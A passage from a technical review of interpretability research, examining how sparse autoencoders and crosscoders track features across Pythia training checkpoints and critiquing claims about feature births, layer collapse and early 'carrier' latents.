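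Hedging, which Shi and colleagues discuss alongside splitting and absorption, occurs when a dictionary is too narrow to give each feature its own latent. A latent for one feature then takes on part of the direction of another feature that often occurs with it, because this reduces the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for French but none for legal text, and half of the French tokens in the sample are legal. French points along (1, 0) with strength 1, and legal text points along (0, 1). If the latent's activation is 1 on every French token, its best decoder vector is the network's average activation vector on those tokens, which includes part of the legal direction.

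That average is (1, 0.1) while the network represents legal text with strength 0.2, and (1, 1) when the strength reaches 2. The cosine between the two decoder vectors is 0.77, not far above the usual threshold of 0.7, although the network's direction for French has not moved. If legal text later has its own latent in the dictionary, the French latent will turn back towards (1, 0). So some of the drift in decoder directions that tracing studies report may come from hedging.

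Trained dictionaries may do these things less often than the theory suggests. Plascencia built data from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions, with pairs of features in which one never appeared without the other, and trained 200 autoencoders on it. None recovered all the true features, and none merged a pair under his strict geometric definition. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their latents pointed in none of the true directions. Splits appeared only in the wider dictionary of 512 latents, in 5 of its 20 runs. Doubling the training in one setting raised the median best cosine with the true features only from 0.727 to 0.729. He used a basic L1 autoencoder and fairly dense data, so top-k dictionaries on language models may do better.

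A good reconstruction score at every checkpoint doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is tracking the network's features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove, in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that many dictionaries can reach zero loss on an approximate objective for very sparse data, and that some of these contain none of the true features. Their analysis also covers crosscoders. Successive dictionaries could therefore, in principle, switch from one such solution to another while the network stays the same. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to directions the researcher already knows. For tracing, this would mean estimating the direction of a labelled concept at each checkpoint and reserving a latent for it, so that the latent's number and meaning could not change.

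Training dictionaries of two or three widths at each checkpoint is a more general control. If the base64 feature splits between the same two checkpoints at every width, a change in the network is the better explanation. If it splits only in the wide dictionary, the split depends on the number of latents available. Ge and colleagues' repeated-text feature failed a test of this kind, since the number of latents that replaced one another grew with dictionary size.

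### How a shared feature can look new in a crosscoder

A crosscoder uses one seed for all checkpoints, but its sparsity penalty also creates false births. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied these in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, using a crosscoder for the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. A latent is usually called "chat-only" if its decoder norm for the base model is close to zero. They identified two ways a feature present in both models could get this label.

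They call one of them complete shrinkage, the effect already described for checkpoints, in which the penalty holds a weak feature's decoder norm at zero. The feature's contribution then stays in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

The other is latent decoupling, in which different latents reconstruct the same feature in the two models. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in both models. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and a norm of 1 in each model incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. Alternatively, a latent with norms of 1 and 0 can represent the feature in the base model, and another with norms of 0 and 1 can represent it in the chat model. Both fire on the same tokens, and the total penalty is again $2\lambda$, so the penalty does not favour describing one shared feature over describing one that vanished and another that appeared.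 Minder and colleagues found pairs like this in practice, with a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

The problem grows with the number of checkpoints. If one latent represents a feature with a norm of 1 through 32 checkpoints, the penalty is $32\lambda$. If two latents divide that period between them, the total is still $32\lambda$, wherever among the 31 possible points the handover falls. Other pressures, such as the limited number of latents, probably prevent most of these splits. But when one latent appears as another with the same firing pattern disappears, the change should count as a handover until other evidence shows that the two represent different features.

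To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues use a test called Latent Scaling. Let $f_j(x_i)$ be the activation of latent $j$ on token $x_i$, $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ its decoder vector for the chat model, and $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ the base model's activation vector. They find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

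They fit $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ to the chat model in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. If the best multiples are 0.6 for the base model and 1.2 for the chat model, the ratio is 0.5, and the feature is present in the base model at half its strength in the chat model. A ratio near zero means the latent really is specific to the chat model. Repeating the fit on the base model's reconstruction and on its reconstruction error shows why a latent with a higher ratio looked chat-specific. A high ratio in the error suggests shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction suggests decoupling.

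The crosscoder with an L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and most of them failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with the BatchTopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and doesn't penalise the norms directly. The rule also discourages decoupling, because two latents for one feature take up two of the fixed number of places. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

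They also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's behaviour. They added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the selected latents with the most chat-specific norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens of a response. The other half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling separated important latents from unimportant ones, but ranking by norms did not. The experiments cover the middle layers of small models, so the size of the problem elsewhere is unknown.

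A rise in decoder norm during a training run doesn't establish that a feature was born then. The feature may have existed earlier, at a level where the penalty suppressed it, which makes the recorded date too late. Or it may have passed from one latent to another, in which case there was no birth. Latent Scaling can check for both, but it needs an adjustment when the checkpoints fall on either side of step 1,000. It looks for the later decoder direction in the earlier activations, and directions turn sharply around that step, so a feature that rotated by 90 degrees would look newly born. Fitting a new probe at the earlier checkpoint, as Ge and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the probe can use any direction.

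The BatchTopK rule could also introduce a new bias in a crosscoder with many checkpoints. It ranks latents by activation multiplied by the sum of their decoder norms. A latent specific to one of two models therefore gets half the score of an equally strong shared latent, and a latent present at just one of 32 checkpoints would get a thirty-second of the score of one present throughout. The rule would then often fail to select short-lived features, making the network's history look more stable than it was. A researcher could avoid this by applying the rule at each checkpoint separately.

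Even after these corrections, a feature that starts to fire on different tokens gets a new latent, so it looks like a new feature. Minder and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### What "present at step 0" means

Early births are also suspect because a dictionary can find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the reconstruction scores and the latents' automatic interpretability ratings were similar to those for trained models.

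The token-level features that Xu and colleagues found at step 0 came from the text, not from training. A latent for "century" at step 0 therefore shows that the word is common in the text and that random weights preserve its identity, but not that the network uses the word. Heap and colleagues recommend that every such study include a randomised baseline and measures of how abstract a feature is, because learned features and regularities in the input can both score high for interpretability.

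Counts of latents can also be misleading. Across four layers of Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues found 3,327 active latents at step 0 and 2,408 at the end of training, so by this count alone the untrained network has more features than the trained one. The structure among the latents is more informative. Only 190 latents at step 0 contained the firing patterns of at least ten others, compared with 751 at step 1,000. Most of the organisation their analysis detects therefore appeared after training began.

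Latents are also less reproducible in untrained networks than in trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its seed comparison on GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well. Different seeds give different sets of readable latents for the same untrained network.

This makes the transition from step 0 to step 1,000 the least reliable in the record. If the dictionary for the untrained network misses some regularities it could have found, they will appear as births at the next checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues' high count of births in the first 1,000 steps may include many of these false births. The collapse occurred when features were matched by decoder direction, whereas Stecher and colleagues match them by firing pattern, which may work better at step 0. Only a control at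 step 0 with their matching rule can show how much of the count is false.

Comparing several untrained networks with different random weights would help interpret the remaining latents from step 0. The networks' directions are unrelated, so latents have to be matched by their firing patterns. If a latent has a counterpart in most of the networks, it reflects the text and the architecture. If it has none, it may reflect this run's starting weights, which is more interesting if the feature persists in later checkpoints. In both cases, "present at step 0" describes the starting conditions, not when the network began to use the feature.

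### When a layer loses nearly all its latents

Sometimes the network and the dictionary both change, and the recorded change can't be attributed to either alone. The best-documented case is layer 11 of Pythia-160M, the last of its twelve layers. Stecher and colleagues found 612 active latents there at step 80,000, 39 at step 120,000 and 37 at the end. In an appendix to the same paper, the count falls from about 426 to about 37, so the starting figure is uncertain, but the drop is steep in both versions.

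It is implausible that every lost latent was a lost feature, because the network would then have discarded more than 90 per cent of what this layer represents while its loss on held-out text kept falling. Stecher and colleagues therefore measured the layer's activations without a dictionary.

The measurements include the average length of the activation vectors, the largest single value in any coordinate, and the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the activations really use. To compute the effective rank, they take the variance along each principal direction, divide by the total to get shares $p_i$, and calculate

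$$R=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, it is about 1.2. These are the results for layer 11:

| Step | Average length | Largest value | Effective rank | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83.9 | 105 | 191 | 838 |
| 40,000 | 93.9 | 138 | 85 | 578 |
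| 80,000 | 62.0 | 108 | 84 | 612 |
| 120,000 | 98.8 | 15.3 | 28 | 39 |
| 143,000 | 108.0 | 15.0 | 13 | 37 |

The network clearly changed between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The largest activation value fell sevenfold while the average vector length rose, so the activations stopped depending on a few extreme coordinates. Their variance also became concentrated in far fewer dimensions. In the study's other three layers, the vectors grew shorter over the same period and their effective rank changed much less.

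The dictionary also reconstructed the layer's activations poorly. Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured the damage on a scale where 1 is the original network and 0 is the result of replacing the activations with their average. The score was −0.33, so the reconstructions were worse than giving the network no information about the token. We therefore can't use the 37 remaining latents, or the disappearance of the others, to describe what the layer was doing.

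Low effective rank was not enough to cause this failure. Layer 11 of the larger Pythia-410M ended with an effective rank of 6, and its dictionary still scored 0.58. That model's last layer, the closest counterpart, kept about 580 active latents and scored 0.33. Stecher and colleagues attribute the failure in Pythia-160M to a combination of changes in which the extreme coordinates vanished, the rank fell, and the remaining variance moved into the directions that the output matrix reads. By the end, those directions held 84 per cent of the activations' variance, compared with 39 per cent of the surviving decoder vectors' variance.

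Stecher and colleagues tested whether the dictionary had trained too little by increasing its training from 128,000 tokens to 1.28 million. The number of active latents went from 37 to 38, and the score rose from −0.33 to 0.01, so the reconstructions became only about as good as using the average activation.

The extra training probably changed little because the same small group of latents kept receiving nearly all the updates. The top-k rule keeps 32 latents per token, and the reconstruction loss updates only those. A sparse dictionary develops varied latents when different tokens need different directions. Here the activations mostly fill about 13 dimensions fairly evenly, so a fixed group of latents can cover those dimensions for every token. If that group has 37 latents, each is active on about 86 per cent of tokens on average. The other latents are almost never selected or updated,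 and ten times as many tokens from the same distribution would leave them as they were. Gao and colleagues added a loss term to revive such latents, but the loss that Stecher and colleagues give does not include one.

This explains why the count did not recover, but another dictionary might still describe the layer. Even the larger budget is under half a per cent of the 300 million tokens that Xu and colleagues used for their first dictionary. The "tenfold" figure is also uncertain, since the paper's standard settings, 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, come to 256,000 tokens, not 128,000. A stronger test would vary the number of active latents, add a term to revive dead latents, and rescale the activations so that directions with little variance count for more, since those directions may carry distinctions that the network needs.

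Layer 11 is best recorded as missing data after step 80,000. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents across the four layers fell from 3,115 to 2,295, and layer 11 accounts for 573 of the 820 lost. Stecher and colleagues note that the drop in layer 11 inflates their late count of deaths for Pythia-160M. That count, 366,000 token-level deaths, is nearly three times the count for Pythia-410M over the same steps.

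### Controls, in the order to run them

The cheapest checks come first, since a failure there can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Measure the activations without a dictionary.** Compute their average length, largest value and effective rank at every checkpoint. Then check that replacing them with the dictionary's reconstruction preserves the network's predictions, and treat any checkpoint where it does not as missing data.
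2. **Match two seeds at every checkpoint, including step 0.** Use the same text, settings and matching rule as for the comparison across checkpoints, and report the two match rates side by side.
3. **Repeat the analysis at another width and sparsity.** For a split or a narrowing, also test whether the original feature is still readable on the tokens that its latent lost.
4. **Test each crosscoder birth at the checkpoints before it.** Fit a new probe for the feature, and look for an older latent with the same firing pattern whose norm falls as the new one rises.
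5. **Compare early features with untrained networks.** Use several sets of random weights and match by firing pattern.

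## Do features that form early shape those that come later?

If some features form in the first 1 per cent of training and last to the end, they may influence which features form later. Stecher and colleagues argue that this happens in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They report that about 50 latents in each model keep stable firing patterns through most of training, that the finished network depends heavily on them, and that most later features organise around them. They call these latents persistent carriers, and the structure around them the carrier scaffold. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

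### What makes a latent a carrier

A persistent carrier is a lineage that is stable in at least four of the study's six checkpoints after step 0 (steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). Pythia-160M has 29 persistent carriers in layer 2, 16 in layer 5, 6 in layer 8 and none in layer 11, where the dictionary failed late in training.

Stecher and colleagues connect latents in a containment graph. They draw an edge from a broader latent to a narrower one in a higher layer if the broader latent fires on a large enough share of the tokens that activate the narrower one. A latent belongs to the scaffold if a path of edges leads to it from at least one carrier.

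These are the main results apart from the ablations:

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Carriers already present at step 1,000 | 37 (73%) | 29 (59%) |
| Survival from step 1,000 to the end, highest quarter by firing entropy | 43% | 38% |
| Survival from step 1,000 to the end, lowest quarter by firing entropy | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| AUROC for predicting carriers from step 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
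| Share of active latents in the scaffold at step 1,000 | 31% | 23% |
| Share of active latents in the scaffold at the end | 64% | 53% |

Firing entropy is high when a latent's activity is spread over many tokens, so the highest quarter consists mostly of broad latents.

### Are the carriers early by definition?

A lineage that covers four of the six checkpoints has to begin by step 40,000. A feature that forms after that, in the last 72 per cent of training, therefore can't be a carrier, however important it becomes.

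Stecher and colleagues also tried stricter definitions on Pythia-160M. Requiring a lineage to be present at five or more checkpoints leaves 43 carriers, of which 86 per cent date from step 1,000. Requiring all six leaves 37, all from step 1,000. They take the rising percentage as a sign that the early commitment is robust. But a lineage present at all six checkpoints is present at step 1,000 by definition, so the last figure had to be 100 per cent. The same 37 lineages are the ones dating from step 1,000 under all three definitions, and the looser definitions add 6 and then 8 lineages that began later.

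The 73 per cent also needs a baseline. Suppose every checkpoint has 3,000 alive latents, and half of them match a latent at the next checkpoint. Then there are 3,000 lineages at step 1,000, and 1,500 new ones begin at each of steps 10,000 and 40,000. If all lineages survive equally well, half of the carriers will date from step 1,000 even if nothing special happened early in training. With 90 per cent matching, the share is 83 per cent. The published shares could therefore be above or below what steady turnover would produce.

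Attention heads give some independent support for early commitment. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which copy earlier text, in three models of about 1 billion parameters. At least 67 per cent of the heads in the final induction circuit were in place after 10 to 40 billion tokens, or about 1 per cent of training. The rest joined slowly, and OLMo had its full set only at step 1,454,000. The measure leaves out early heads that later dropped out of the circuit, so it doesn't show how many there were.

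### Why broad latents survive

The survival rates don't fit the carrier counts. Pythia-160M had 3,198 alive latents at step 1,000. A quarter of them is about 800, and a survival rate of 43 per cent would leave about 344, yet only 37 lineages run unbroken from step 1,000 to the end. An appendix restricts the survival calculation to latents born at step 1,000, but with so few survivors there could have been at most about 350 births, in what Stecher and colleagues describe as the busiest period of training. They may have measured survival in another way, for example by matching latents at step 1,000 directly with those at the final checkpoint.

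Broad latents probably do outlast narrow ones in the record, but the method would produce some of this gap even if all features lasted equally long. A rare latent drops below the alive threshold after narrowing slightly, while one that fires on 2,000 tokens can lose most of them and still count as alive. Frequent latents are also easier to match, as Paulo and Belrose found. The same-checkpoint control would show how much of the gap remains after allowing for these two effects.

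### What happens when the carriers are removed?

To test how important the carriers are, Stecher and colleagues replace each carrier's activation with its average, in all four layers at once, and measure how much the prediction loss rises. (In their methods section, they instead describe setting the activations to zero, which could give different results for latents that fire often.) The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.90 means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5.

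They compare the carriers with two other groups. Non-persistent roots are in the top tier of the containment hierarchy but lasted for fewer than four checkpoints. Leaves are in the bottom tier, and Stecher and colleagues chose ones with firing rates similar to the carriers'. The rises in loss, with 95 per cent intervals, were:

| Group removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
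| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

For Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap a good deal, so the data only weakly support the claim that persistence adds importance. Because both groups were tested on the same 32 chunks of text, an interval for the difference between them would be a better test than comparing two separate intervals. Stecher and colleagues also report a roughly 91-fold gap between carriers and leaves, but that ratio has little meaning because the effect of removing the leaves can't be distinguished from zero.

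The carriers stand out clearly in Pythia-410M, but there the leaves matter more than the non-persistent roots. If a broad position in the containment graph made a latent important, the roots should matter more. Differences in firing rate may explain this. Stecher and colleagues matched the leaves to the carriers by firing rate, but they matched the roots only by number, layer and tier. If the carriers fire more often than the other roots, removing them disturbs more tokens, whether or not their persistence matters. A comparison group of short-lived roots with the same firing rates as the carriers would settle this.

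Their results for layer 17 of Pythia-410M also weaken the link between persistence and importance. None of the latents present there at step 1,000 became carriers, yet removing a group of broad early latents from that layer still had a measurable effect.

### Which carriers matter?

Stecher and colleagues gave a language model each carrier's eight strongest tokens and asked it to label the latent and rate its confidence. In Pythia-160M, 32 carriers got labels with high or medium confidence, such as word endings or connectives like "however". The other 19 mostly respond to fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, web page separators, and the symbol that replaces unreadable text.

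Removing those 19 together raised the loss by 0.91 nats (interval 0.06 to 2.55), while removing the 32 readable ones raised it by 0.001 (interval −0.31 to 0.17). The paper argues that the scaffold result would hold even without the byte-level latents. The scaffold may keep its shape without them, but not its importance, because excluding them leaves almost nothing of the 0.90 nats.

The wide interval for the 19 suggests that a few of the 32 text chunks account for much of the damage. A passage full of broken characters could do this, since the network would predict very poorly there without the latents that detect them. If so, the carriers matter mainly for handling unusual text. Reporting the loss separately for chunks with and without broken characters would test this.

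Ablating a component at the end of training also reveals little about what it did earlier. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that helps lower the score of a repeated name. Replacing the head's output in the finished model cut the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference in scores, from 3.79 to 1.13. But the head's suppression was weak when the model performed worst on this task, and became strong only around the time the model's performance recovered. Its importance in the finished model is therefore not evidence that it guided the earlier stages.

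### Early firing patterns and late directions

Stecher and colleagues argue that a carrier's function, by which they mean its firing pattern, settles before its direction. This is partly a selection effect, because the matching rule continues a lineage only if its firing pattern stays similar. Carriers are therefore latents selected for stable firing patterns but not for stable directions. If researchers chose lineages by decoder cosine instead, the survivors would have more stable directions, and their firing patterns might look less settled.

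To measure how much the later changes of direction matter, Stecher and colleagues replaced each carrier's decoder direction in the final dictionary with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers altogether. Replacing only the encoder rows with their early versions raised it by 0.58 and 0.44. They conclude that most of the carriers' importance comes from the later calibration of their directions.

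A transplant can do more damage than removal simply because the feature's direction has changed. Suppose a feature has strength 1 along one direction, and that direction turned by 90 degrees after step 1,000. Removing the latent leaves a squared error of 1. Restoring its early direction leaves the same error and adds a vector of length 1 in a wrong direction, so the squared error is 2. The result would be expected if the network's whole coordinate system turned after step 1,000, as the evidence from crosscoders suggests. It shows that old directions don't fit the finished network, but not that the network improved those features.

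It is also unclear what Stecher and colleagues transplanted for the later carriers. Fourteen of the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M and 20 of the 49 in Pythia-410M had no matched latent at step 1,000, so they had no early direction to restore.

### Can one pick out the carriers at step 1,000?

Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on six properties of each latent's firing at step 1,000 to predict which latents would become carriers. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 for Pythia-160M. Firing entropy contributed most, followed by the number of other latents each latent contained.

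The score is less useful in practice than it sounds, because carriers are rare. In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 3,198 alive latents at step 1,000 went on to become carriers. Taking the latents with the highest predicted probabilities gives:

| Latents selected | Future carriers among them | Share of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 370 | 17 | 4.6% |

The classifier's top 370 latents include 17 of the 37 carriers, while a random selection of 370 would include about four. But a developer who monitored the top 370 would miss the other 20 carriers, and 353 of the monitored latents would be false alarms.

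The classifier may be predicting which latents the matching procedure can follow rather than which features the network keeps, because broad latents have more reliable correlations and rarely fall below the alive threshold. To test this, a researcher could train a second dictionary at step 1,000 and use the same six properties to predict which latents have a counterpart in it. If that also gives an AUROC of about 0.80, the classifier can perform as well as it does without any information about later training.

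Two details of the published analysis need correcting. The main text and the appendix each list six properties, but only some appear in both lists. Stecher and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.76 when they hold out layer 11 of Pythia-160M, but that layer has no carriers, and AUROC is undefined without positive examples.

### Does the rest of the network grow around the carriers?

The most direct claim about influence is that the carriers "seed" later features. The evidence is the growth of the containment graph, which for Pythia-160M goes as follows:

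| Step | Active latents | In the scaffold | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 987 | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 1,202 | 33.3% |
| 40,000 | 3,054 | 1,433 | 46.9% |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 1,396 | 44.8% |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 1,415 | 61.7% |
| 143,000 | 2,408 | 1,535 | 63.7% |

About half of the rise happened between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The scaffold gained only 19 latents in that period, and the share rose mainly because the failure in layer 11 reduced the number of active latents. If that number had stayed the same, the share at step 120,000 would have been about 45 per cent. Pythia-410M had no such failure, and its share still rose from 23 to 53 per cent, so the growth isn't just an artefact of that failure.

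The edges are hard to interpret because the printed formula for co-firing lift looks like a misprint. Standard lift is the share of all tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the product of their firing rates. The printed formula has the same denominator, but its numerator is the share of the narrower latent's tokens on which both fire. Most unrelated pairs would pass the lift test as printed. Readers would need the code to tell which version produced the graph, though the cut-off that limits chance edges to ten gives some protection in either case.

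The published example doesn't follow the printed rules. Latent 4795 in layer 8 fires on words such as "Although" and "However" at the start of sentences, and Stecher and colleagues list 15 direct descendants. The rules allow edges only to higher layers, but none of the descendants is in a higher layer: four are in layer 2, four in layer 5 and seven in layer 8. The rules also describe edges between pairs of carriers, while the scaffold includes 1,484 latents that aren't carriers.

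Many of the descendants have no clear relation in meaning to the latent above them. One responds to hashtags and function words, and another to modifiers between slashes. Stecher and colleagues consider only three of the broad descendants real specialisations of latent 4795. Across the scaffold, they find that the two latents joined by an edge share fewer than half of their top eight tokens in 99.6 per cent of cases. They present this as evidence that the graph is compositional and not just a taxonomy. It also fits the simpler explanation that a broad latent fires in many places, and narrow latents often happen to fire in the same places.

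The relation is weaker still along paths of several edges. Suppose carrier A fires on 120 of the 200 tokens of latent B, and B fires on 60 of the 100 tokens of latent C. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, C is in the scaffold. But A and C might never fire together, because the 60 tokens that B shares with C could all be among the 80 on which B fires without A.

The decoder directions of connected latents are more informative. In Pythia-410M their median cosine similarity is about 0.43, which Stecher and colleagues report is 4.3 times the median for carriers in the same pairs of layers whose containment was too low for an edge. Chance overlap in firing doesn't explain this difference. But each layer of a transformer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a feature present in layer 4 is often still present in layer 11. Some edges probably connect two latents that represent the same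 feature. Their directions would then be similar even if neither had influenced the other's formation.

Stecher and colleagues also report a statistical test showing that births come before broadening events in the first phase of training, from step 0 to step 1,000. Their checkpoints allow only one comparison within that phase. Testing whether one event precedes another requires several successive measurements, so it is hard to see how these checkpoints could have supported the test.

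### How stable are the results across seeds?

The number of carriers varied little between seeds, and at least 70 per cent of them were broad at birth each time. Removing carriers also harmed performance more than removing non-persistent roots in every replication of Pythia-410M. Stecher and colleagues don't report the same for Pythia-160M, where the difference was already less certain.

These replications make it unlikely that the 410M result depended on a lucky seed. They don't address the objections above, because every run used the same definition of a carrier, the same alive threshold and the same containment rule.

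### What kind of experiment would show influence?

Overlap between an early and a late feature can arise in three ways. The early feature may have helped the late one form, both may reflect the same regularity in the text, or the late one may be a narrow feature that falls within a broad early one. To tell these apart, a researcher has to prevent the early feature from forming, or remove it, then continue training and see what fails to develop.

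Removing a feature from a finished network tests whether the network uses it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studied intermediate quantities that small networks learn, such as the carry in addition. Removing the carry from the activations of a network that adds 16-bit numbers raised its test loss from less than one billionth to 0.03, while removing the first operand changed nothing. The network clearly uses the carry once it has learned to add, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could have learned another method if the carry had been unavailable during training.

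An intervention during training can also give a different result from one afterwards. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a single-author preprint, a model had learned a behaviour from examples that warned against it. Setting four associated latents to zero while the model generated text left the rate of the behaviour at 88 per cent, while fine-tuning the model with those latents held at zero lowered it to 0 per cent. Fine-tuning alone can remove a behaviour, so interpreting this result requires a control fine-tuned without holding the latents at zero. Still, the result shows why researchers shouldn't substitute one kind of ablation for the other.

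### Suppressing syntax in BERT

The closest experiment to the one needed concerns attention patterns rather than dictionary features. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. During ordinary training, some attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the model becomes much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

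To find out whether the later ability depends on the earlier pattern, they add a term to the loss:

$$L(x)=L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x)+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between related words, and a negative one rewards it.

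With the penalty on throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never occurred. This result alone could mean that the model needs syntactic attention to learn grammar, or that it needs syntactic attention whenever it judges a sentence. In the second case, the penalty would be blocking the ability itself rather than its development.

Chen and colleagues also switched the penalty off partway through training. Switching it off after 3,000 steps made the model better than an ordinary one for some time, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed model developed another way of lowering its loss. When the penalty stayed on past that point, performance suffered and syntactic attention remained blocked long after the penalty ended. This is better evidence that earlier learning affects later learning, because the models were then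 trained on the same loss function and differed only in what they had already learned.

The penalty acts on attention between all grammatically related words at once, so the result doesn't show that a specific early feature was responsible. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that similar penalties, on induction heads as well as syntactic attention, made two-layer GPT-2 models better at predicting human reading behaviour. Early structure can evidently compete with other things a network might learn, as well as support them.

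### Training without a signal for copying

Structures that appear together don't always depend on each other. Induction heads form at about the time when language models begin to learn from examples in their input, so Olsson and colleagues suggested that the heads drive many such abilities. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model of about 1 billion parameters on the same text as Pythia, but leaving out the loss on the 31.7 per cent of tokens that an induction head could predict by copying.

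The change reduced copying, as intended. In an ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80 per cent on the standard test of attention for copying, compared with one in the modified model. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy and the modified one with 13.3 per cent. A third model, for which Şahin and colleagues left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the loss of copying didn't come from training on fewer tokens.

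They then tested 34 tasks where the model has to infer a rule from five examples and produce an answer that isn't in the text, such as naming the capital of a country not in the examples. The modified model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6 per cent. When the examples couldn't contain the right answer, the modified model did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. Someone who looked only at checkpoints could have seen induction heads form before this ability and inferred that the heads led to it.

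The intervention reduced copying without eliminating it, and the main comparison uses one seed. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the modified model also did much worse under the standard test, scoring 9.4 per cent against the unmodified model's 39.2 per cent. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that containment or early formation implies influence.

### When early structure gets in the way

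Early learning can also prevent later learning. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, continued training Pythia-70M on plain text for varying periods, then added passages of repeated tokens, which encourage an induction circuit to form. When the passages were added immediately, the circuit took about 506 steps to form. After 600 steps of plain text it took about 1,108, and after 3,600 it did not form within a further 4,400 steps.

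Dong then reset different parts of the attention heads in models whose waiting period had been too long. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn the circuit in all six runs, but resetting the weights that determine what they pass on restored it in none of six, the same as no reset. The attention patterns seem to have become specialized for the plain text during the waiting period, leaving too few heads available for the new circuit.

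This is close to a removal-and-resume experiment, and it shows that early structure influences later structure. But the reset affects whole blocks of weights, so it can't show which early features interfered. The paper is also a single-author preprint on small models, and larger ones were slower to lose the ability to learn the circuit.

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found a similar effect in a much simpler network with two parallel pathways. When one pathway was disabled for the first 150 passes through the data, the other learned all the features. Disabling the same pathway late in training had almost no effect. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the failure of layer 11 in Pythia-160M could be an event of this type, but it happened more than halfway through training, when critical periods should be over.

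### Removing one feature and resuming training

No published study seems to have removed a feature tracked by a dictionary during pretraining, resumed training, and recorded what failed to form. The experiment looks feasible for a model the size of Pythia-160M, whose checkpoints and data order are public. A researcher could restart the model from step 1,000 in several copies, all trained on the same batches:

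| Copy | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Untouched | none |
| Carrier removed | suppress the contribution of one future carrier |
| Matched latent removed | suppress a short-lived latent with the same firing rate |
| Random direction removed | suppress a direction of the same strength, chosen at random |

The feature has to stay suppressed while the network trains, because the network could relearn it after a single removal. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons for particular concepts from models fine-tuned to recognise names, and the models regained their performance within a few epochs of retraining. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) developed a framework that can maintain the suppression by holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout the training of a small transformer.

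A fixed direction won't work either, because directions turn sharply after step 1,000. The researcher would have to fit a new probe for the carrier's tokens every few hundred steps and suppress the direction it finds. The suppression should also be temporary, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues switched off their penalty. If later features are missing only during the suppression, they may need the carrier to function. If they are still missing long after it ends, the carrier affected how they formed.

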